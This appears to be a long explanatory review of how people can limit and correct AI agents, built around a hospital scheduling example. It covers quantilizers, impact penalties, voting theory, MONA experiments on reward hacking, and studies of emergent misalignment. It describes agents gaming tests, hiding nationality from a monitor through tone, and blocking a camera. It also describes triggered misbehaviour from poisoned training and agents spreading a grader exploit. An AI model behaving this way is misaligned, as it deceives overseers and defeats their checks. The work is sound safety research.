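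The hospital agent's £500 rule is a very poor measure of this kind, because it treats two sedations at the same price as alike even if one patient is much frailer. A language model would probably do better, but an agent may know that it should ask the user and still not ask. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a set of 156 invented scenarios, every model stopped to ask the user less often when acting than when judging a proposed action.

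Most of the hospital agent's individual decisions are low-stakes, because someone can return gloves or move appointments. The delay in correcting its mistakes is a bigger problem. Managers took ten days to trace the faulty definition of "waiting", and the agent made 20,000 decisions in that time. With k = 20,000, Christiano's expression is larger than the worst possible loss until the agent has made 400 million decisions, which takes about 550 years. The tighter bound, √(kT), still allows an average loss per decision of about a sixth of ρ after one year. These are worst-case limits, and the fault in the example spoils only 20 bookings a day, or 1% of the agent's actions. But managers who rely on the guarantee without checking how bad the faults are have very little protection in the agent's first years.

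The managers could let the agent handle reversible matters alone and learn from corrections afterwards, but require it to ask a named person before doing anything irreversible. This would greatly reduce the number of questions, and each proof would apply to the decisions that suit it. But somebody would have to sort the decisions before the agent starts, and the sorting is another standing rule, which can have unnoticed faults, as the £500 rule did.

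## Rules for ranking tasks and limiting side effects

An agent that asks a named person before doing anything irreversible still makes thousands of other decisions alone, following its rules for ranking tasks and limiting side effects. Critics claim that one faulty rule can spoil every task, and researchers have written down enough rules of both kinds to check that claim.

### Choosing among the better ordinary actions

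Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, designed the quantilizer (2016), a rule that limits how hard an agent pursues a goal. It starts from a base distribution, which lists the actions an ordinary person might take and how often they would take each one. The agent ranks these actions by the stated objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its ordinary frequency. With q = 1, the agent imitates people. As q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring action in the base distribution.

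Suppose clerks are equally likely to draw up any of 1,000 schedules, one of which harms a patient in a way the objective ignores. A clerk picks the harmful schedule one time in 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the ten schedules with the shortest waits, so it chooses the harmful one at most one time in ten. A maximiser chooses it every time if it has the shortest waits of all.

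A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was among ordinary people, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm from ordinary people's actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, adds that no strategy that keeps expected harm this low does better on the objective. An agent that only needs a good-enough result could still build a maximiser to get it. Ordinary people rarely do that, so a quantilizer rarely would either.

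This result helps the proponents, because nobody has to list the harms. Ordinary behaviour shows what people avoid, and one rule covers both hernia appointments and glove orders. But the agent also picks up the faults in ordinary behaviour. If clerks already favour patients whose paperwork moves quickly, the agent may make such bookings up to 1/q times as often as the clerks do.

The limit applies to each task separately, so the risk adds up. Suppose a clerk's usual way of doing a task has a one-in-a-million risk of a serious accident. With q = 0.01, the agent's risk is at most one in 10,000 per task. Over 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one accident can reach 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, compared with 0.1% for clerks doing the same work.

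Proponents can answer by setting one risk budget for all tasks. If managers accept a total risk B over N tasks, each with ordinary risk p, then q must be at least N × p ÷ B. With p at one in a million and a total risk of 1%, q must be at least 0.1 for 1,000 tasks. For 10,000 tasks it must be 1, and the agent can only imitate the clerks. The managers have to decide how much total risk of a serious accident to accept, and they have to estimate p for an event so rare that the hospital may never have seen one.

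The guarantee also assumes that the effects missing from the objective are never good. *When to use quantilization* examines what happens without this assumption. Some ordinary schedules may do unnoticed good and others unnoticed harm, and the two cancel out on average. If the top 1% contains only the harmful ones, the ordinary average does not limit the damage, and only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. The post considers this the right model for fully general, autonomous tasks. It leaves it to experiments to settle whether Taylor's assumption fits some narrower tasks.

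MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A clerk who chose at random from her usual range would make ten top-1% choices in a row only once in 10²⁰ attempts, so the series would be extraordinary even though each choice is within that range. If every schedule puts its extra sessions on a Friday evening, one schedule hurts nobody, but a month of them exhausts the theatre staff. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends Taylor's method to series of decisions, with an unknown penalty at each step, and finds that the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. However, it assumes that the penalties are independent, which doesn't fit the Friday evenings because the strain on staff builds up.

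The agent could instead treat the whole month as one action and choose from the top 1% of ordinary months. The limit for 1,000 tasks is again 100 times the clerks' 0.1%, or 10%, but it now also covers harm that comes from the pattern. But good and bad scores mostly even out over a month. If the scores of the 1,000 tasks vary independently and follow a bell curve, choosing among months yields only about 3% of the improvement from choosing within each task.

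### Penalising side effects

A quantilizer limits how unusual an agent's choices can be, whereas an impact penalty limits how much they change the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an agent the utility

U = u − μR

where u is its task, R measures its impact and μ sets how much impact matters. They keep u bounded so that the agent can't accept a huge penalty in return for a huge gain. They hope that such an AI would be safe even with a badly chosen goal, and that designers wouldn't have to describe the harms.

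Everything an AI does changes something, if only the positions of some atoms, so the impact measure R should count only the changes that matter. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest tracking billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest change that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. An AI that was taking over the world would almost certainly affect some of them.

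Every such penalty needs a baseline, a state of the world to compare the actual one with. Armstrong and Levinstein use a world in which nobody switched the AI on. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use small simulated worlds to show how baselines go wrong. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent has a reason to stop anything from changing. In a restaurant with a conveyor belt, it takes a dish of sushi off the belt so that a hungry customer can't eat it. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acts, it has a reason to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

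The third baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues adapt from Alexander Turner and colleagues, is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by putting the vase back. But it also has no reason to undo harmful side effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe an agent that goes shopping and leaves the front door open, so that the wind may knock over a vase indoors. The agent has already been penalized for that vase, and closing the door wouldn't reduce the penalty. They add that skipping an action isn't always harmless, since a car on a motorway crashes if the driver does nothing. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

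Designers also need a way to measure distance from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues use relative reachability, the average reduction in the agent's ability to reach each possible state. Unlike cruder measures, it gives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one, but each additional broken vase adds less. Suppose there are a hundred vases, each whole or broken, and the agent can't repair them. Breaking the first rules out half of all the combinations, which adds 0.5 to the penalty. The second adds 0.25 and the eleventh about 0.0005. An agent that has already done a lot of damage can therefore do more with almost no added penalty, whereas Barrington's allowance for risk shrinks as an agent uses it.

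Turner's own measure, attainable utility, avoids this. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. If the set includes a goal for keeping each vase whole, every broken vase adds the same penalty. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) starts from the idea that an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the correct one, even if nobody knows what that is. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's later work on the method, even random goals make agents behave cautiously while still completing tasks. This supports the proponents, though the evidence comes from simulated worlds. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, places reachability and attainable utility in one family of measures, which add up changes in several kinds of value. Someone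 has to choose which kinds to include and how much weight to give each one.

### How large a penalty, and of what

Choosing μ is risky. Engineers would naturally start with a μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the engineers might lower μ a million times without effect and then skip past the safe range into the dangerous one on the next step. In some cases there may be no safe range.

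*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a partial solution, a method that adjusts the scale of the penalty while the agent works and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Simple methods of this kind raise the scale a lot after each bad outcome and lower it a little after each good one. The designers don't need to know the right scale at the start, so people correct a standing rule from task to task, as the proponents recommend. But people have to notice the bad outcomes and be able to accept them. A limit of 1% would still allow 20 bad actions a day out of the hospital agent's 2,000, which may be tolerable for misplaced bookings but not for overdoses.

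Some penalties give the wrong result at any scale. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions each yield product worth 100, but one releases 10 kg of toxic waste and the other 15 kg of oxygen. With a penalty of λ per kilogram, the AI earns 100 − 10λ from the toxic reaction and 100 − 15λ from the harmless one. It therefore chooses the toxic reaction when λ is below 10 and shuts the plant down when λ is above 10, but never chooses the harmless reaction.

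Shah, who had defined narrow value learning, argued from difficulties like these that an impact penalty can't be free of human values, rule out every catastrophe, and leave the AI useful all at once. People could have cared so much about human superiority at games that the Go program AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe to them. A penalty that contains no information about what people care about would have to forbid AlphaGo in case they did, and much else for the same reason. Shah didn't claim to have a proof, and Turner answered that researchers had wrongly written off impact measures before. But Krakovna said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that she pretty much agreed with Shah that a penalty can't be both free of human values and useful.

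Shah's argument supports the critics, but it doesn't require designers to write down everything people value. In the chemical plant, designers only need to know which waste is poisonous. Lindner and colleagues also suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback. The AI would show an operator both reactions, and she would choose the one that releases oxygen. The penalty then only has to detect large changes, and people decide case by case whether they are good.

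This reply depends on agents that ask, which designers can't take for granted. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports training small language-model agents on pairs of examples that isolate a particular kind of mistake. None of the trained versions learned to ask when a new task left it unclear which contact the user meant. The paper agrees with earlier work that agents have to see examples of asking to learn to do it. It also notes that researchers on language-model agents have mostly tested for side effects instead of training against them, so there is little evidence yet on how the penalties from simulated worlds carry over to these agents.

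### Strict priority and weights

Two tasks can both stay within their limits and still need the same nurses, so an agent needs a way to rank them. The simplest ranking rule puts considerations in order, such as "safety first, then waiting times, then cost", and counts a lower one only when the options tie on all the higher ones. This rule needs no weights, and it suits minimum requirements such as consent, which an agent should not trade for shorter queues.

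Real options hardly ever tie on safety, however, because everything carries some risk. Suppose that schedule A has a 20 in a billion risk of causing a death and schedule B a 21 in a billion risk, but B halves everyone's wait. Strict priority requires choosing A. Waiting times would almost never affect a decision, although the managers ranked them second.

Barrington keeps strict priority but rounds the expected harm to the nearest multiple of some number n. If n is 0.001 expected deaths, both schedules round to zero and B ranks higher. He rounds expected harm instead of probability so that the number of people at risk still matters. A 1 in 100,000 risk to one person rounds to zero, but the same risk to a million people means ten expected deaths. Choosing n is a value judgement, because extra risk is one consideration among others when expected harm is below half of n, but outweighs any benefit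 above that point.

Rounding small risks to zero can also give an agent a reason to avoid information. In Barrington's example, Ronnie aims a revolver at Amber. One of its 100 chambers is loaded, and his rule rounds a 1% risk of killing one person to zero. If the loaded chamber has come up, many other people will die unless he fires. If an empty one has come up, nobody is in danger and firing would only frighten her. Under his rule he ought to fire, but if he knew which chamber had come up, he ought not to fire in either case. Barrington thinks this is plausible for someone with absolute duties. However, it means that Ronnie would prefer not to check the chamber. A booking agent with the same rule could do better by its own standards by leaving a patient's allergy record unopened.

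Designers already give some people's instructions to an AI strict priority over others'. Researchers at OpenAI proposed an "instruction hierarchy" in 2024, in which instructions from the company that deploys a language model outrank those from its users, and both outrank any text the model reads while using tools. This helps when a supplier hides instructions to the model in an invoice. It doesn't resolve conflicts between the managers of cardiology and maternity, because they have the same rank.

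The agent could give each ward's wishes a weight and add them up, but then it needs a common scale. Suppose each ward rates the possible rotas from 0 for the worst on the list to 10 for the best. With two rotas on the list, each ward gives 10 to its favourite and 0 to the other, so the totals tie at 10. Now somebody adds a third rota that would close cardiology for the night. Cardiology gives it 0 and raises maternity's favourite to 6, because that rota is no longer the worst on the list. Maternity has no use for the new rota and also gives it 0. Maternity's favourite now wins by 16 to 10, although neither ward has changed its mind about the two original rotas. Either ward can win by getting a rota added that would be a disaster for the other.

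In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining several people's rankings of three or more options can always produce a consistent ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, ignoring options that aren't at stake, and not simply following one person. Hospitals commonly drop the last condition and let the duty manager decide. That is harder to accept where no single person has the right to decide for everyone.

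### Majority votes that go in circles

The managers might prefer to vote on each change the agent proposes. Suppose x is the present rota, y is the same rota with a shorter handover between shifts, and a and b are two rotas that move staff between wards. The three managers rank them as follows.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager 1 | x | y | b | a |
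| Manager 2 | a | x | y | b |
| Manager 3 | b | a | x | y |

The agent proposes replacing x with a, and managers 2 and 3 vote in favour. It then proposes b instead of a, and managers 1 and 3 agree. Finally it proposes y instead of b, and managers 1 and 2 agree. Each manager has won two votes out of three, so none has more reason to complain than the others. But the group has moved from x to y, even though all three managers prefer x to y.

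In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other, unless the voters' ideals happen to line up in a special way. His theorem applies when options differ in at least two respects, such as staffing and opening hours, and each voter prefers options closer to their own ideal. Suppose three managers' ideal plans form a triangle with sides of 10, and the present plan is at its centre. Three successive proposals, each of which brings two managers closer to their ideals, can leave all three much worse off.

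| | Manager 1's distance from ideal | Manager 2's | Manager 3's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present plan | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| After the first vote | 5.6 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| After the second | 14.6 | 5.2 | 11.0 |
| After the third | 14.2 | 19.6 | 10.4 |

Whoever chooses the order of the proposals has great power over the result, and here the agent chooses it. If the agent's proxy rewards shorter handovers and the agent searches for proposals that will pass, it can describe every rota accurately, deceive nobody, and still find a sequence of proposals that leads to y.

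Proponents can reasonably reply that the managers should compare the result with the starting point from time to time. At y, all three managers would vote to go back to x. One step earlier, at b, managers 1 and 2 would vote to go back. The managers could also require every change to beat both the current rota and the original one. The agent could then move them from x to a, but they would reject b because it loses to x, and y because it loses to both a and x. In McKelvey's setting, the same test stops the drift at the second vote.

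The choice of starting point matters, as it does for impact penalties. If the managers compare each month's rota only with the previous month's, every step from x to y passes. If they always compare with the rota of 1 January, they will blame the agent for changes caused by a flu season or a resignation, unless somebody works out what the rota would have looked like without the agent. The test also favours whatever rota was in place at the start. Manager 3 likes b best, and most of the group prefers b to a, but the group can't have b because it loses to a rota that manager 3 ranks third. The managers therefore have to decide whether the present rota should have that advantage.

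### Small steps that people approve one at a time

A group can also drift without any conflict between its members. In a 1966 essay, the economist Alfred Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions". His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Travellers could rely on the railway in the worst weather, but they took a car, bus or plane whenever that suited them better, and the railway lost its passengers and closed. Each traveller made a reasonable choice about one journey, but no one asked them whether they would pay to keep the railway.

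Armstrong and Levinstein describe a similar effect in AIs and propose using it. One AI supplies the horizontal coordinate for aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid, and another supplies the vertical one. Each acts as if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss and its own coordinate would change almost nothing. Each coordinate therefore counts as low impact, but together they deflect the asteroid. Two AIs could cause harm in the same way, and Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that many low-impact AIs might together have a large impact. They suggest making the AIs indifferent to one another's existence and outputs, but call this a patch for a particular issue.

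Tight caps on scope, such as two named clinics, a fixed budget and a date in March, are the simplest protection for a single task, and they make mistakes easy to find. But they don't limit the number of tasks, and the managers have to decide which effects count as inside the clinics, because a nurse who moves to one of them for the extra sessions leaves a gap somewhere else.

A budget that all tasks share does limit the total. If the managers allow the agent to displace 100 of other people's bookings a month across all its tasks, it can no longer displace 1,500 in steps of five. But the budget brings back the problems of ranking. If it covers lost rest breaks as well as displaced bookings, somebody has to decide how many bookings equal one rest break. When the budget runs low, somebody has to decide whose task gets what is left. If the rule is first come, first served, the wards will learn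 to send their requests early in the month, before the budget runs out.

The managers can notice such behaviour within a month or two and repair the rule at the next review.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann (who directs the ARIA programme) and colleagues argue that people could lose the ability to make such repairs. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending and consent. As organisations hand one job after another to AI, each for a good reason, that dependence weakens, and people lose influence over the institutions that would have to reverse the change. This could happen even if every AI followed its instructions. The argument concerns whole societies, and nobody has measured how far the process would go or whether people would stop it in time.

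If Kulveit and colleagues are right, comparing the present with the starting point isn't enough, because people may prefer the starting point and be unable to return to it. A hospital has the same problem on a small scale when its staff forget how to draw up a rota. It could have them prepare one month's rota each year by hand, which would be less efficient that month. Like Kahn's travellers, the managers would have to decide how much they were willing to give up to keep an option they seldom used.

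## Experiments on correcting AI systems step by step

During training, an AI agent can learn a series of steps that each look acceptable but together defeat the purpose of the task. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a remedy in which an overseer judges each step and later results don't count. Other researchers introduced a fault in one narrow task, measured how far it spread to unrelated tasks, and tried to remove it with further training.

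### Rewarding one step at a time

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to choose those that bring more reward. An agent is reward hacking when it earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses hacks that take several steps, none of which would be enough alone. These are hard to catch because an early step can undermine the check on a later one.

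Ordinary training makes such plans pay. At step i, it pushes the agent to maximise

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

which is the present reward plus every later one up to the last step, T. An action that earns nothing now is worth taking if it raises later rewards, whether or not anyone understands why it does. MONA (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") replaces this total with

rᵢ + Aᵢ

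where Aᵢ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer, who may be a person or a model standing in for one, makes the forecast without seeing how the action turned out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps that looked useful to the overseer.

Suppose an agent could spend one step disabling an alarm, which would let it collect a reward of 2 later instead of 1. Under ordinary training, that step is worth 2 and the honest alternative is worth 1. An overseer who sees no use in disabling the alarm might forecast 0.8 for it and 1 for the honest step, so a MONA agent learns the honest one. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick, as long as they can't see how the step would help.

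Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control anything after its current step. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's forecast, for example by making a bad action sound promising. It could also carry out the first half of a hack by chance if that half looked good on its own, though they consider this much less dangerous than searching for a hack.

### Tests, loans and a camera

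In two of the three settings, the agent was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In one setting, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and repeated each kind of training ten times. They told the agent that it was a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at such problems to improve, and they believe this affected what it learned.

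After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. Its tests were all correct, and its code passed them. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. Both agents tried multi-step tricks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

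In the loan setting, the agent had to accept or reject invented applications. The researchers built the data so that the "right" answer always agreed with the applicant's nationality (accept if Welsh, reject if English) but agreed with the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. The agent first summarised the application, and a monitor penalised any hint of nationality. The agent then decided from its summary alone, earning 1 point for a right answer and losing 1 for a wrong one. An agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points (0.7 − 0.3).

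The agent with ordinary training scored above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise (less than 0.002 on a scale up to 1). It had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily when the applicant was English and then use that tone to make its decision. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in the tone, probably because the model already avoided mentioning nationality before training.

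The last setting was a simulated four-by-four grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points for each step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects one going in. The agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. In the data DeepMind released, an agent with ordinary training did this 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

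The researchers also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned this behavior in about as many steps as a new agent needs to learn the task. This supports the proponents, because changing how the agent earned its reward removed an established fault. However, the overseer's forecasts in this test came from a perfect solution to the puzzle, and a hospital would not have such a solution for its own tasks.

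Farquhar and colleagues also built a setting in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning for a penny. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent, and they left the setting out of their main results. The remaining settings can show that MONA stops certain hacks, but not how often such hacks arise in ordinary work.

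### What the overseer has to foresee

In the grid, the researchers added random errors to the overseer's forecasts. With small errors, the agent did the task as intended more consistently. With large ones, it had to consider rewards several steps ahead to do well. The researchers could still find a number of steps at which it performed strongly without blocking the camera, but when it looked further ahead, it blocked the camera again. The safe number of steps was larger when blocking the camera took more moves. Someone training an agent for real work wouldn't know how many moves such a trick takes, and would have to guess low.

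In the loan setting, basing approval on evidence instead of a forecast did more damage, although it looked like an improvement. Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the resulting score as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to put nationality into the tone of its summaries again, and the frozen copy responded to the tone without being trained to. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens in the world.

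This result supports the critics of task-by-task input. The method of producing approvals is a standing rule, because it applies to every step of every task, and one plausible mistake in it brought the exploit back across all the loan decisions. The researchers found the problem by swapping nationalities, and they knew to do so because they had built the incentive for the exploit into the experiment.

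Even with sound approvals, MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. The programming agent could write code that recognises each expected test and prints the answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately, so the method relies on people's ability to judge single steps. MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained on people's approval would be unlikely to learn that move.

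Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems. They think developers can still rely on monitoring and on patching reward hacks as they appear. Patching works only if people notice the bad behaviour, fix it without breaking the agent, and deploy the repaired version, all before serious harm occurs. These conditions amount to a high correction capacity and a short correction delay, and Farquhar and colleagues expect them to fail as systems become more capable.

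Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried to replace the perfect forecasts in the grid with forecasts learned from examples. He trained two small models, one to estimate how likely a step was to belong to the intended behaviour and the other how likely it was to belong to the hack, and used the difference between the two estimates as the approval. The table compares his best run with DeepMind's released results.

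| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended | Did neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with perfect forecasts | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with learned forecasts | 0% | 11.9% | about 88% |

The zero in the bottom row is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. He trained each version for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring back the hack.

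### When a fault leaves its task

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a fault learned in one task can spread to many others. They gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o further training on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In the hospital example, this would be like training the agent on careless glove orders and making it careless about consent.

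Betley and colleagues ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when users had asked for it to teach a class. The apparent cause was training on harmful answers to users who hadn't asked for them.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Wrong advice in any one area made GPT-4o misbehave broadly, and correct advice on the same questions did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misbehavior than absurd advice. The effect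 also appeared in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when it was trained with a grader that gave higher scores to wrong answers.

To find out why the fault spread, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI split GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2 million features and looked for those that grew stronger after the bad training. One corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original model produced misbehaviour, and weakening it in the damaged models suppressed the misbehaviour. This suggests that the bad advice strengthened a kind of character the model could already play, which then appeared in every subject. The feature sometimes signalled a problem before it showed in the model's answers, which could shorten the correction delay.

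Results vary widely across other models. Training Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more affected. In most cases, the models learned the narrow task before they began to misbehave, so stopping training early avoided the broader misbehavior and kept over 90% of the performance on the task.

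The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions as well as the model. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) had a language model rate test questions by how easily they might draw out misbehaviour, without seeing the damaged models' answers. Two small open models generally gave more misaligned answers to the questions with higher ratings. A single rate, such as the 40.7%, therefore describes one model, one set of training data and one list of questions.

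A hospital agent could learn to exploit its grader during ordinary training, as the DeepMind agents did, even though nobody would deliberately train it on insecure code or bad car advice. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe Anthropic's finding that language models which learned to exploit their graders in its training environments then misbehaved on unrelated tests. Working at the UK's AI Security Institute, they looked for the same effect outside a company's production system. A reader of their post noted that misalignment rates were low on all the tests but one, and that the error bars were fairly wide.

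At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after a model learned to exploit graders on real coding tasks, but they found more deception and more sabotage of oversight. This is worrying for the dispute over standing rules because an agent that starts to mislead its overseers makes every other fault harder to correct, while a fault such as mispricing gloves affects only one kind of task.

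These experiments all changed the model through further training. A manager's bad instruction doesn't change the model, so the damage can stay within her task. The danger arises if the developers later train on her approvals, which is how Christiano, in his low-stakes argument, expects them to correct a system. If she has approved a few hundred subtly bad schedules, the next version of the agent may learn bad behavior that extends beyond scheduling.

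### Whether repairs hold

Training on thousands of examples of insecure code had caused GPT-4o to misbehave. Wang and colleagues then trained the model further on harmless examples, and about 200 of these fully suppressed the misbehaviour. The researchers report that the repair could work even with examples unrelated to alignment.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model recovered within 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice barely affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, the risky advice could corrupt the repaired model again.

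Rao and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent about the repair. In their summary, they write that the rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for length, but in their detailed results the model still recovers soon after safe training begins. It is safer to conclude that a good repair gives little protection against later bad data. They tested one model with 400 answers per check, and they warn that the original effect may also depend on superficial features of the data.

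Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a different weakness after training GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The model looked almost completely repaired on the usual test questions. When asked to write its answers to the same questions as text inside a Python program, a format resembling the original training, it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, at a rate of 0.41%. The rate was 0% for a model never trained on insecure code.

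That rate amounts to about ten answers in 2,400, which is easy to miss. A tester who knew the right trigger and read 100 answers would see no misbehaviour about two times in three (0.9959¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.66). Without knowing the trigger, a tester would need to read far more answers.

Much larger faults can go unnoticed in the same way when training data mixes bad examples with good ones, as ordinary training data does. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were insecure code. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions and 22.3% of the time with the Python instruction. In another test, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored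 on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues also retested the control in which users had asked for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 had seemed unharmed, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a note that it was for a class. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

Dilution and repair improve error locality in one sense, because the misbehaviour no longer appears everywhere. But the remaining fault is not confined to one task. The fishing trip had nothing to do with cooking, and the Python instruction only affected the format of an answer. If the hospital agent learned a fault from supply orders on a particular form, it might show the fault again with any patient record that used a similar form, where the managers would have no reason to look for it.

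Developers have also tried to prevent the spread by stating during training that the fault is allowed, so that the model does not learn it as part of its character. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by hiding 90 examples whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography among 3,000 ordinary ones. GPT-4.1 trained without the precaution gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same format as the 90 examples. They then trained ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, and seven of these gave that name at most 1% of the time. The rate rose to nearly 100% when the instruction was repeated in the test, and it was also high for some models after the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

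This last result is a difficulty for anyone who expects to correct an agent by telling it what not to do. But the result varied widely between training runs, and a differently worded precaution suppressed the problem except when the test instruction was very close to the original. Dubiński and colleagues still consider these repairs useful because they lowered the rate of misbehaviour even with the triggers present.

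Repairs that don't retrain the model have only partly succeeded. In the experiment with Llama, researchers added a pattern associated with honest answers to the model's internal activity while it ran. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. But the model scored higher on a test of honesty than the undamaged model, so a developer who checked only for honesty would have thought the repair was complete.

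### Faults that agents pass on

All of these researchers knew what fault they had planted and could test for it soon after training with single questions. Their results show whether a fault spread in the models they used and whether a repair survived the tests they chose, but not what happens over months of use, when people keep adding instructions and developers keep retraining on the results. None of them tested error locality directly by planting the same fault once in an instruction and once in a standing rule.

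A simulation at Google DeepMind came closer to the case of a shared rule. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes 100 agents working together on 71 open mathematics problems. Whenever an agent submitted successfully, the system copied its file to a library that all the others could read. The rule makes sense because it saves the agents from solving the same problem repeatedly. Then one agent found a way to exploit the system that evaluated submissions.

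The exploit spread through the library and later through messages between agents. Some agents were reluctant at first, but a group of them adopted it under pressure to compete. A fault in the evaluation system and a sensible rule about sharing successes were enough to spread the exploit from one agent to others, without further training of the kind that Betley and Wang used.

Some of the agents objected to the cheating without outside prompting. They also had a tool for privately reporting bugs and grievances, but nobody was actively monitoring the reports.

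## Experiments on people checking AI work

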